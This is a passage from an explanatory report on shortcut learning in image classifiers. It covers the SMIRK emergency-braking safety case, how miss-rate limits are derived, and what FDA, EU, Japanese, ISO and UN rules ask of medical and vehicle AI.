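| 6. Deployment | Tests of the complete system, and a log of expected errors that the system must tolerate |

If a later stage reveals a problem, the developers return to an earlier one. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They keep the verification data from the developers, who might otherwise correct the particular failures it reveals but not the wider fault. A test for a suspected shortcut fits into the verification stage.

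### SMIRK and the usual argument

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an experimental emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and published the argument with the software and data. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If it does, the car brakes unless an anomaly detector finds that the object looks too different from the training images. The detector is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian, which can be fatal because the driver cannot counteract it.

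The usual argument for a component like this has five premises:

1. The developer has specified the conditions of use.
2. The test data represent those conditions.
3. Measured performance in them meets a limit derived from the hazard.
4. The developer left no important condition untested.
5. Somebody will notice changes after release.

If all five are true, the component is acceptably safe for its stated use. A shortcut can make any of them false while the test results still look good.

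### The conditions of use

Borg and colleagues specified SMIRK's operating conditions narrowly. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. AMLAS calls for similar detail in medicine, including the types and settings of the X-ray machines.

Even a detailed specification can omit the condition on which a shortcut depends. A pneumothorax classifier's developers might specify adults, a list of scanners and a suspected pneumothorax, but say nothing about chest drains. Doctors would have no warning that the classifier is less reliable for untreated patients. The developers can add to the specification any cue that a dataset audit or a test for reliance reveals, but not one that nobody has suspected.

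### Whether the data represent those conditions

For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues generated images of eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. They used three figures for development, two for internal testing and three for verification, so the network could not pass by recognising figures it had already seen. But the scenery hardly varied, apart from moving clouds, so a network that relied on how a figure stands out against green fields would pass on all three sets.

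Borg and colleagues ran into a problem that looks like a shortcut. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless somebody adds it, so the network had very few examples of objects that were not pedestrians. It had probably learned to treat any object on the road as a pedestrian, which works if every object is one. The team had to add images of a cylinder before the network could distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes. Even then, it produced false detections in 0.21% of the verification images within 80 metres, above the limit of 0.1%, and about half of these detections were of pyramids. The anomaly detector rejected all the shapes and reduced the rate to 0.015%.

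Mixing simulated and real images carries a different risk. Hawkins and colleagues describe a dataset in which the simulated images include a higher share of hazardous scenes, because these are hard to record on real roads. They warn that a model may overfit to flaws in the simulated images. A model that uses these flaws as a shortcut to recognise hazards will still pass a test with the same mixture. Developers can check for this by scoring real and simulated images separately, and by testing the same objects against new backgrounds. Doubt remains about any feature they did not think to vary, but it matters less for SMIRK, because its claim covers only the simulator and Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

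### From a crash target to a miss rate

A limit such as "95% sensitivity" is weak evidence of safety unless the developer can show how many crashes or missed diagnoses it would allow. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues point out in *The missing link* (2021) that earlier safety cases for self-driving cars skipped this step. One template included two sample claims, that there would be at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but did not explain how the second supports the first.

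Salay and colleagues start from a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and work down to the detector:

1. List the hazardous situations, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in each.
2. Estimate how often each situation occurs and how often such a sequence would end in a crash. This determines how often the sequence may occur.
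3. Divide this allowance between conditions that affect perception, such as fog, taking into account how common they are.
4. Convert the result into error rates for single images, which developers can measure.

Suppose the limit is one crash with a pedestrian per 10 million km. A pedestrian is in the car's path once every 10,000 km, and half of the pedestrians the detector misses are hit. The largest acceptable miss rate, m, is then

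1/10,000 × m × 0.5 = 1/10,000,000, so m = 0.2%

Now suppose the detector relies on zebra crossings. It misses 0.1% of the pedestrians at crossings, who make up 80% of the total, and 5% of the others. Its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%, more than five times the limit. A test set recorded only at crossings would give a miss rate of 0.1%, and the detector would pass. The third step prevents this only if the developer lists "away from a crossing" as a condition.

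Shortcuts also complicate the last step. A detector that misses 10% of images at random has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing five in a row. Misses caused by the background tend to persist from one image to the next, so the chance of five in a row could be close to 10%. Developers therefore have to measure errors over whole encounters as well as single images. Doubt will remain about the crash target itself and about how often each situation occurs.

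### A limit met only on average

Borg and colleagues adapted SMIRK's limits from earlier research, including an example in AMLAS, rather than calculating them in this way, and checked in simulation that they were adequate. One limit allows SMIRK to miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres. The miss rate on the verification set was 0.18% for the network alone and 3.2% with the anomaly detector, which sometimes rejects real pedestrians.

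The extra misses were very unevenly distributed. Each of the three figures in the verification set appeared in about 69,300 images, counting all distances:

| Figure | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

In most of the images where SMIRK missed the child, the child was more than 80 metres away, beyond the range SMIRK has to cover. But the published counts imply that all the extra misses occurred within 50 metres. About a third of the images at that range show the construction worker, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of the images showing him at that range, more than the limit allows.

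The anomaly detector's training images showed three adults in casual or business clothes, so it probably rejected the worker because he looked unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity was a good sign of a non-pedestrian in the development data, but it fails for pedestrians dressed differently, and SMIRK's specification includes road workers. The data include only one such figure, so the effect of his clothes can't be separated from that of his build. Testing the same figure in several outfits would separate them.

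SMIRK also missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that it performs worse for these pedestrians.

### Conditions that nobody tested

ISO 21448, a safety standard for vehicles, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that developers should reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A shortcut can lead developers to put a scenario in the wrong category. Suppose a detector finds adults crossing the road in daylight in every test, but every test took place at a zebra crossing. The developers may record the scenario as known and not hazardous, even though the detector may be relying on the crossing's markings.

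Borg and colleagues identified 2,430 combinations of the car's speed and a pedestrian's position, distance, appearance, speed and direction. They chose 25 that together covered every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. Testing pairs saves a lot of work but can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as a construction worker at a particular distance and angle.

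SMIRK passed the four scenarios, out of 25, that included the worker, and passed them again when the team repeated them with small random changes. By the zero-failure rule, these eight passes are compatible with failure in up to 31% of encounters, even if they are independent. The failure rate per encounter may also be higher than the rate for single images, because once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter.

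Slice discovery and searches in simulation can reveal conditions missing from the developers' list, but they cannot show that the list is complete.

### Changes after release

AMLAS requires developers to monitor whether their assumptions still hold in use. For example, a car whose detector works only in daylight can measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk. A change that matters only because the classifier relies on a shortcut is harder to notice. If the shortcut is a scanner mark and the hospital stops using it, the images will look almost the same, and a monitor that compares them with the training images may not detect the change.

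*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns readable rules linking a detector's errors to conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. Developers can use the error rate under each rule as evidence in the safety case, with a margin for sampling error, and the monitor can use the same rules to warn the car while it is driving. But the rules can only include conditions that the car measures or records, so without a record of crossings the monitor could not learn that the detector relies on them.

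SMIRK's anomaly detector has different blind spots. It originally examined the whole image, which worked well for nightfall and heavy fog but not for simple shapes, so the team restricted it to the area around the detected object. It is now less suited to detecting changes in the surroundings. It also runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it cannot catch pedestrians the network misses.

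To find misses, developers have to compare the cases that the model cleared with another source, such as patients' later diagnoses. The hospital in the earlier example sees 20 diseased members of a subgroup each year. It would expect to miss one of them at a miss rate of 5% and four at 20%, so it could take years to distinguish a real increase from chance.

### Confirmation bias

Critics object that assurance arguments encourage confirmation bias. The people who write them want to show that the system is safe, so they may look mainly for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. Shortcuts add to this risk because they produce plenty of good test results.

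SMIRK's safety case gives some grounds for this concern. Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most troublesome group, found that SMIRK met its requirements for them, and concluded that it met all its requirements. Their log of known errors includes partly visible pedestrians, distant children and unreliable anomaly detection at close range, but not the construction worker. The limit on repeated misses is also inconsistent. The written rule allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. The measured rate of 2.3% meets only the second. One limit may be a misprint. Neither problem proves bias, but a reviewer trying to disprove the claims would have been more likely to notice them.

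One way to strengthen an assurance argument is to include reasons its claims might be false. Salay and colleagues mention an earlier template that emphasises these reasons, called "defeaters". For the claim that SMIRK recognises pedestrians whatever they wear, a defeater would be that the anomaly detector may reject clothes that weren't in its training images. The developers would then have to test more outfits, narrow the claim or record the doubt.

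Independent review is another safeguard. The company that led SMIRK's verification had no part in developing the model. Reviewers also inspected the requirements and data specifications individually before comparing findings, and the team used the results to estimate how much work remained. In the simplest version, if one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find, so it can be far too low if neither reviewer thinks to look for shortcuts.

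The inspection of the requirements led the team to add a rule that SMIRK must recognise pedestrians regardless of their appearance. The construction worker's results cast doubt on whether SMIRK meets that rule. The reviewers and the verification team all came from organisations in the project, so they may have shared its assumptions. However, Borg and colleagues published the error counts for each group, so people outside the project can check the conclusions.

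## What medical regulators ask for and what is reported

A hospital that buys an image classifier often receives much less information than Borg and colleagues published about SMIRK, partly because of what regulators ask for. Some of their demands are legally binding on manufacturers. Others are guidance on how a regulator expects manufacturers to meet the law, though they may meet it another way. Researchers can also follow voluntary reporting standards, which are checklists of what a published study should contain.

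### Binding rules in the United States

American law treats software that analyses medical images to help diagnose patients as a medical device. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that some software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt, but not if its purpose is to analyse medical images. Most imaging software reaches the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device can use a De Novo request instead, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

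Some types of device also have binding rules about testing. For one class of software that helps doctors read scans, US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a test set with "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts". Examples in the rule include groups defined by confounders, other diseases and how the images were taken. A manufacturer that suspects that chest drains are confounding its results would therefore have good reason to test its software on patients with and without them. The rule does not specify a number of cases, so the manufacturer and the FDA have to decide what is sufficient.

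### The FDA's draft guidance

The most detailed American recommendations are in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance issued on 7 January 2025 and still a draft in early October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents the agency publishes if it has the resources. The head of the FDA's device centre said in spring 2026 that a final version was planned, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it has since become a top priority for fiscal year 2027. Even the final version will not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means that something is recommended.

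The FDA describes shortcuts clearly in the draft. It warns that a model can learn features peculiar to a scanner or a clinic, for example when one instrument took all the images of diseased patients, or when photographs of melanomas include a ruler. It adds that such a fault is particularly hard to find if the test data contain the same confounder. (FDA staff also helped to write G-AUDIT, the method described earlier for screening datasets for such cues.)

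The draft therefore recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that the manufacturer keep the test data from the model's developers. The manufacturer should also explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it sells. Otherwise it could adjust the model after seeing the test results, and the test data would no longer be independent.

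The FDA considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites "may be appropriate". It favours a mix of settings, such as a large teaching hospital and a community hospital. Testing at three sites can reveal a shortcut that fails at one of them, but by the zero-failure rule, passing at all three is weak evidence about other hospitals. The FDA also warns that foreign data may not reflect American patients or medical practice, and that AI devices may need a higher share of American test data than other devices.

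### Subgroups, uncertainty and labelling

Besides demographic subgroups, the draft recommends subgroups based on disease severity and subtype, hospital, equipment, the user's skill where relevant, and other confounders that may affect performance. It says the manufacturer should plan these analyses in advance, along with the sample size, the criteria for success and a correction for multiple comparisons.

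However, the FDA recommends including enough cases to draw a firm conclusion about a subgroup only where the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. For other subgroups it asks for "reasonable numbers of patients", so that the results have some meaning. A manufacturer could therefore report that its classifier detected 10 of 12 untreated pneumothoraces, a sensitivity of 83% with a Wilson interval of 55% to 95%. The draft recommends a confidence interval with every performance estimate in the product's labelling, which would at least let a hospital see how uncertain the estimate from those 12 cases is.

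Labelling includes the instructions and other written material that accompany a device. The law requires adequate directions for safe use, and the draft suggests what these could contain for an AI product:

- the kinds of image and equipment for which the product is suitable
- the sources, sites, size and patient mix of the development and test data
- results for important subgroups, at each threshold that users can choose
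- known limitations, such as a rare form of disease with few training cases

For a pneumothorax classifier, such a label could include a warning to doctors that most of the positive training cases already had a chest drain, but only if the manufacturer had recorded which cases had one.

The FDA also distinguishes the model's own performance from that of a doctor using it. Software that assists a radiologist usually needs a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. Such a study can show whether doctors catch the software's mistakes, but it can also make a shortcut harder to find. A radiologist who sees an untreated pneumothorax may correct the classifier's miss, and the combined score will look good. The manufacturer needs the model's separate results to see how often doctors corrected it.

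### Updating a model under a change control plan

A manufacturer that retrains a classifier may need a new FDA submission before it can sell the updated version. But US law lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan states which modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that updates the plan covers need no new marketing application.

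The guidance on these plans is final (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025), unlike the broader draft. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) dates the draft of the plan guidance to April 2023 and its first final version to 4 December 2024. The FDA issued the current version on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The guidance's recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer can change a device without a new application only if it follows the plan the FDA authorised.

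A plan has three main parts: the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a model retrained on images from a new scanner, the process could work like this:

1. The manufacturer collects new images as the plan describes and sets some aside for testing.
2. It retrains the model by the procedure in the plan.
3. It tests the new version against criteria fixed in the plan, both overall and in named subgroups.
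4. If the model meets every criterion, the manufacturer releases it and updates the labelling. If not, the old version stays in use, or the manufacturer applies to the FDA in the ordinary way.

The protection depends on the criteria. If a plan required only that overall sensitivity not fall, the manufacturer could release an update like the one in the earlier example, which detected more cases of a disease's common form but missed more of its rare form. A separate criterion for the rare form could prevent that release if the test set had enough rare cases.

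Retraining can also create a new shortcut. If the new scanner's images come mainly from an intensive care unit, the model may learn to associate that scanner with disease. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat its shortcut tests on each version. It also needs fresh test cases from time to time to keep the test set independent of the model.

### Two European laws for the same product

In the European Union, most diagnostic image classifiers must meet two laws, the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to demonstrate the device's safety and clinical performance for its intended use and to monitor it after release. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls in a risk class that requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that EU governments designate to check products. The AI Act classifies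 AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs this assessment.

The AI Act adds duties directly relevant to shortcut learning. Developers must train, validate and test the system on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting where it will be used. They must also examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety. Where appropriate, the instructions must include performance for particular groups of people. The manufacturer can combine the paperwork for the AI Act and the medical-device rules, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the medical-device assessment. Under a rule similar to the American plans, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification under the Act, but the manufacturer must still follow the medical-device rules on changes.

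These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the original AI Act, they would have applied to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the European Commission's proposal, the later date was for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices, so a diagnostic classifier's high-risk duties should begin on 2 August 2028. The Medical Device Regulation applies throughout. The high-risk duties could still change, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

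### Voluntary reporting standards

Two reporting standards cover most published studies of diagnostic classifiers. STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses disease, and TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers following STARD-AI should explain where their data came from and how they divided the data, while those following TRIPOD+AI should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. A journal may require either checklist, but neither determines whether a company can sell a product.

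A study can follow a checklist completely and still describe a classifier that relies on a shortcut, but following the checklist gives readers a better chance of noticing. If a paper states that every positive image came from one hospital and every negative image from another, a reader can recognise the same fault that early COVID-19 collections had, without access to the model.

### What studies of commercial products report

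In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) examined how often studies of radiology products on sale report demographic subgroups. They note that current rules do not require manufacturers to publish the evidence they submit for approval, so doctors depend heavily on published studies. Their search, which ended in November 2024, found 545 studies validating 252 products. More than half of the products (135) had only one study.

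Of the 545 studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race and ethnicity, but only 77 gave both the size of a subgroup and the product's performance in it:

| Subgroups by | Studies with patient numbers | Studies with results | Studies with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |

Ninety-two of these studies concerned organs such as the breast or prostate, so it would be unfair to expect them to report results by sex. Of the other 453, only 13% gave both figures for men and women. The 77 studies that gave both figures for at least one of these groups covered 52 products, so about four fifths of all the products had no such published study.

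Newer studies were not clearly more likely to report subgroup results. The odds rose by an estimated 4% per publication year, but the confidence interval runs from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Walston and colleagues also found no evidence that sponsorship by a manufacturer was linked to such reporting, though that estimate is very uncertain, with an interval running from half the odds to nearly double.

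They also calculated how badly a product could perform in a subgroup without contradicting its overall score. If every missed case belongs to one subgroup, its sensitivity is

minimum sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / subgroup's share of the cases

Across the 27 studies in the review, the chest X-ray product Lunit Insight CXR had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If women also made up 47% of the patients with disease, the product's sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%, assuming it missed no men with disease. Women's share of the patients with disease may differ from their share of all patients, which would change this limit. If a group makes up 14% of cases, a product could miss every case in that group and still have an overall sensitivity of 86%. These figures are mathematical limits, not estimates, and nothing in the review suggests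 that Lunit Insight CXR performs this badly for women.

Publishing the missing results would not always help, because many datasets are too small. Walston and colleagues checked 21 tuberculosis datasets and found that 14 probably had too few cases to analyse by sex. They calculated that if sensitivity is 90%, measuring it to within five percentage points for each sex requires at least 139 males and 139 females with tuberculosis. If 10% of those tested have the disease, a study would need about 2,800 people, but one study with this prevalence had only 1,232. Another tested 5,887 people, but only 0.3% of them, about 18, had tuberculosis.

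A few of the 14 datasets narrowly missed the threshold and would have passed with a less strict margin. But the threshold is only for measuring sensitivity in each sex, and confirming a small difference between the sexes would take many more cases.

The review covered sex, age, and race and ethnicity, so it does not show how often studies report results by scanner, hospital or treatment, which are often the groups where a shortcut would appear most directly.

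### What Japanese package inserts contain

Doctors may look first at a product's package insert, a document that Japanese law requires. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan's regulator had approved by the end of 2024. No insert included all three of the patients' age, sex, and nationality or ethnicity, and none broke down performance by any of them. Sixteen reported only the number of cases, with no description of the patients.

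Three inserts gave separate results for each maker of scanner or X-ray machine. In some cases, these are more useful for detecting shortcuts than demographic results would be. Several test sets were too small to divide into subgroups. The inserts for four products list tests on 30, 36, 50 and 64 cases or images.

Twelve products were also tested with doctors using them. Kikuchi and colleagues found that doctors performed better with the software, and most of the inserts gave results by the doctors' specialty or experience. A hospital could therefore learn more from them about which doctors benefited than about which patients the software missed.

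The regulator may have seen more information than the inserts contain, and Kikuchi and colleagues note that manufacturers sometimes publish details elsewhere. Their review is therefore good evidence about what doctors can easily find out, but it does not show that the products were poorly tested or work badly for any group.

### Monitoring after release

Once a product is on sale, American law requires its manufacturer to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. These reports rarely reveal a gradual loss of sensitivity, because a missed diagnosis may look like an ordinary medical error. The FDA therefore recommends in its draft that manufacturers actively monitor performance. It generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) submission, but it can require one for a new type of device or as a condition of premarket approval.

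Delayed labels make this monitoring difficult. A patient the classifier flags may have a confirming scan within days, but one it misses may return months later or go to another hospital. The earlier the hospital calculates the classifier's sensitivity, the higher the result will be. Suppose 100 patients have the disease and the classifier flags 90 of them. If only four of the ten missed patients return within three months, the hospital will calculate a sensitivity of 90/94, or 96%, instead of 90%.

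Without waiting for diagnoses, the hospital can track the scanner model, the image settings, the patients' ages and the share of images flagged. Changes in these over time are called drift, but drift does not show whether accuracy has fallen. More flagged images may mean more disease or more false alarms, and a software update may change every image slightly without affecting accuracy.

One of the Japanese inserts shows how much a change of scanner might matter. It covers a Siemens product that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans, and Kikuchi and colleagues list its results by scanner maker:

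| Scanner maker | Sensitivity | False positives per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 69% | 2.9 |
| GE | 65% | 2.0 |
| Philips | 67% | 1.5 |
| Canon | 69% | 1.3 |

If the scanners caused these differences, a hospital that replaced its Canon machines with Siemens ones would get more than twice as many false positives with no change in sensitivity. Monitoring only missed nodules would not detect the increase. The test had 232 cases, an average of 58 per maker, from five institutions and two public databases, so the differences could be due to the patients or to chance. They are still large enough that the hospital should check its false positives after the change.

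A stable average can also hide a failing subgroup. Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people a year, of whom 1,000 have the disease, and the classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Fifty of the diseased patients have their X-rays taken on portable machines. The hospital replaces these machines, and sensitivity for the 50 patients falls to 60%, which means 15 more missed cases a year:

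| What the hospital monitors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 10,800 | 10,785 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 89.985% |
| Overall sensitivity | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| Sensitivity on portable machines | 90% | 60% |

The fall in overall sensitivity is smaller than the uncertainty in a year's figures, about 1.9 percentage points either way. If sensitivity for the other 950 patients rose to 91.6% in the same year, the overall figure would not fall. The separate figure for portable machines would reveal the problem, because the confidence interval for 30 detections out of 50 runs from 46% to 72%. The hospital could calculate that figure only if it recorded the type of machine for every image and found the missed patients. To find those patients sooner, radiologists could read a random sample of the images the classifier cleared, with extra images from the portable machines.

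## What vehicle standards and regulators ask for

Regulators can assess a diagnostic classifier as a product, but a pedestrian detector is only one part of a car. Vehicle laws therefore mostly concern the whole vehicle, and the detailed expectations for a detector are in engineering standards. Manufacturers follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or a customer's contract requires them to.

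### How the standards divide the work

Four standards matter most for a camera network:

| Standard | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A failing memory chip changes some of the detector's weights |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as designed, but not well enough | The detector misses pedestrians away from zebra crossings |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both kinds of hazard in AI components | The training images show too few pedestrians away from crossings |
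| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | The case does not explain why the car is safe on roads without crossings |

A shortcut falls under ISO 21448 because a network that relies on zebra crossings is doing what it learned in training. Patel and colleagues call such weaknesses functional insufficiencies, as opposed to the malfunctions that ISO 26262 covers. The Uber software in the Tempe crash also followed its programmed rule when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions, so a search for broken parts would not have found that problem.

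ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both older standards to AI. It covers requirements, data, testing and retraining after release, but sets no maximum error rate. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because AI has so many uses in vehicles and changes so quickly. Each developer has to build an assurance argument for its own project. ISO already lists the document for revision.

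UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and its behaviour around other road users, and lists the topics the case must address. It does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks either. A developer could use ISO/PAS 8800 to argue that the detector is good enough, and UL 4600 to look for gaps in the argument for the whole car.

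### A shortcut before and after its discovery

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. For a detector that relies on zebra crossings, they could contain these scenarios:

| Area | Before anyone discovers the shortcut | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | Pedestrian at a crossing in daylight | Pedestrian at a crossing in daylight |
| 2. Known, hazardous | Pedestrian in thick fog | Pedestrian in thick fog; pedestrian away from a crossing |
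| 3. Unknown, hazardous | Pedestrian away from a crossing | Failures that nobody has found yet |
| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | Pedestrian at a crossing with an untested paint colour, which the detector handles | The same |

The discovery moves the scenario from area 3 to area 2 but does not make the pedestrian any safer. The developers have to retrain the detector, add another sensor or keep the car off such roads. If they retrain it, they need new tests before they can move the scenario to area 1. They can estimate the risk in area 2 by testing its scenarios, but they can't do the same for area 3 because they have no list of the scenarios in it.

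### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a stop-sign detector for British roads. BSI, the British standards body, published this worked example by Richard Hawkins, who also led the work on AMLAS. The example goes through the process once and leaves out some of the requirements.

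It starts from the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles and derives three requirements for the detector:

- It detects a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- It reports a stop sign where there is none in at most 1% of frames. (The wording is ambiguous, but this is the most plausible reading.)
- It locates each sign to within 1.2 metres.

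Hawkins combines these into a single score, mean average precision, which reflects missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The detector has to score at least 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction by other objects.

The first requirement counts single frames, so it does not distinguish scattered misses from persistent misses that a background can cause. If a car passes 100 stop signs and its detector misses five of them in every frame, the detector still scores 95%, but the car could drive through five junctions without stopping.

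The training data are about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, collected on German roads. The team in the example checks that the camera is comparable, removes signs that Britain does not use, and balances the number of images per sign. Hawkins also requires images for every viable combination of the listed conditions. The numbers of levels for these conditions multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some may never occur. If the images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 30, fewer than one per type of sign. Even if the classifier missed none of 30 test images, that would only support a claim that its miss rate is below about 10%.

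When the team finds too few images with heavy rain, it creates more. It uses a generative model for rain and glare and a simple mathematical model for fog, then inspects a random sample of the generated images. The generated rain images may contain traces of the generation process, as the generated X-rays did, so the team would still need some real ones for comparison.

People who did not develop the detector assemble the verification data. They add extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They also increase artificial haze until the detector fails. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins wants the detector to do at least as well in fog as a competent human driver, but the example gives no human score. The assurance argument links the requirements, data, development log and test results.

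This process would probably not reveal that a detector relies on a background cue, because none of the six conditions changes what surrounds the sign. Germans drive on the right, so most signs there stand to the right of the car, while in Britain most stand to the left. A detector that relied on signs being on the right could pass in all six conditions if the verification images were also German. The team also starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, which may have already learned other shortcuts.

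ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a reason to look for such cues, because it requires verification to provide confidence that the system has no unintended properties. A team could add "surroundings" as a seventh condition. It could place the same sign in front of hedges, shops and parked lorries, on both sides of the road, and erase signs from images of junctions to check whether the detector still reports them. The team would have to think of these tests itself, because the specification leaves the choice of conditions to the developer.

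### The United Nations rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global requirements for fully automated driving. It voted separately on identical rules under two agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, China and Canada are not parties to it and voted for the version under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Countries must adopt domestic rules to apply the 1998 version, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

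The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July, it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is therefore late January 2027, although according to some news reports in June, it was expected within about a month.

WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) summarises manufacturers' main duties. They need an audited safety management system and must show that the car drives at least as well as a competent human. They must test it in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and monitor it after release. The car must also record safety-relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must document a comprehensive safety case.

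According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A fixed test with a standard dummy at a marked crossing could miss a shortcut. An assessor reading a safety case can ask about other places, but has to know what to ask. The guidance on what evidence to provide was still a draft before a meeting in mid-September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

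The rules do not cover driver-assistance systems, so they would not apply to the Tesla system that NHTSA is investigating for crashes in poor visibility, as long as a driver has to supervise it.

### European, British and American law

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under Regulation 2022/1426, an authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management and tests the vehicle before sale. The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of driving as a guide to acceptable risk. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to support a claim that it meets that rate.

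The EU's AI Act affects carmakers only indirectly. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it has to take into account the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as using data suited to the place where the system will be used.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive itself and makes a company responsible for how it drives. The Act requires safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves most of the technical requirements to detailed regulations. In 2025 the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

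In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves them before sale. NHTSA can investigate a vehicle afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The manufacturer may fix the defect by sending the cars a software update. Under a standing order from 2021, which NHTSA revised in 2025, companies must also report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance.

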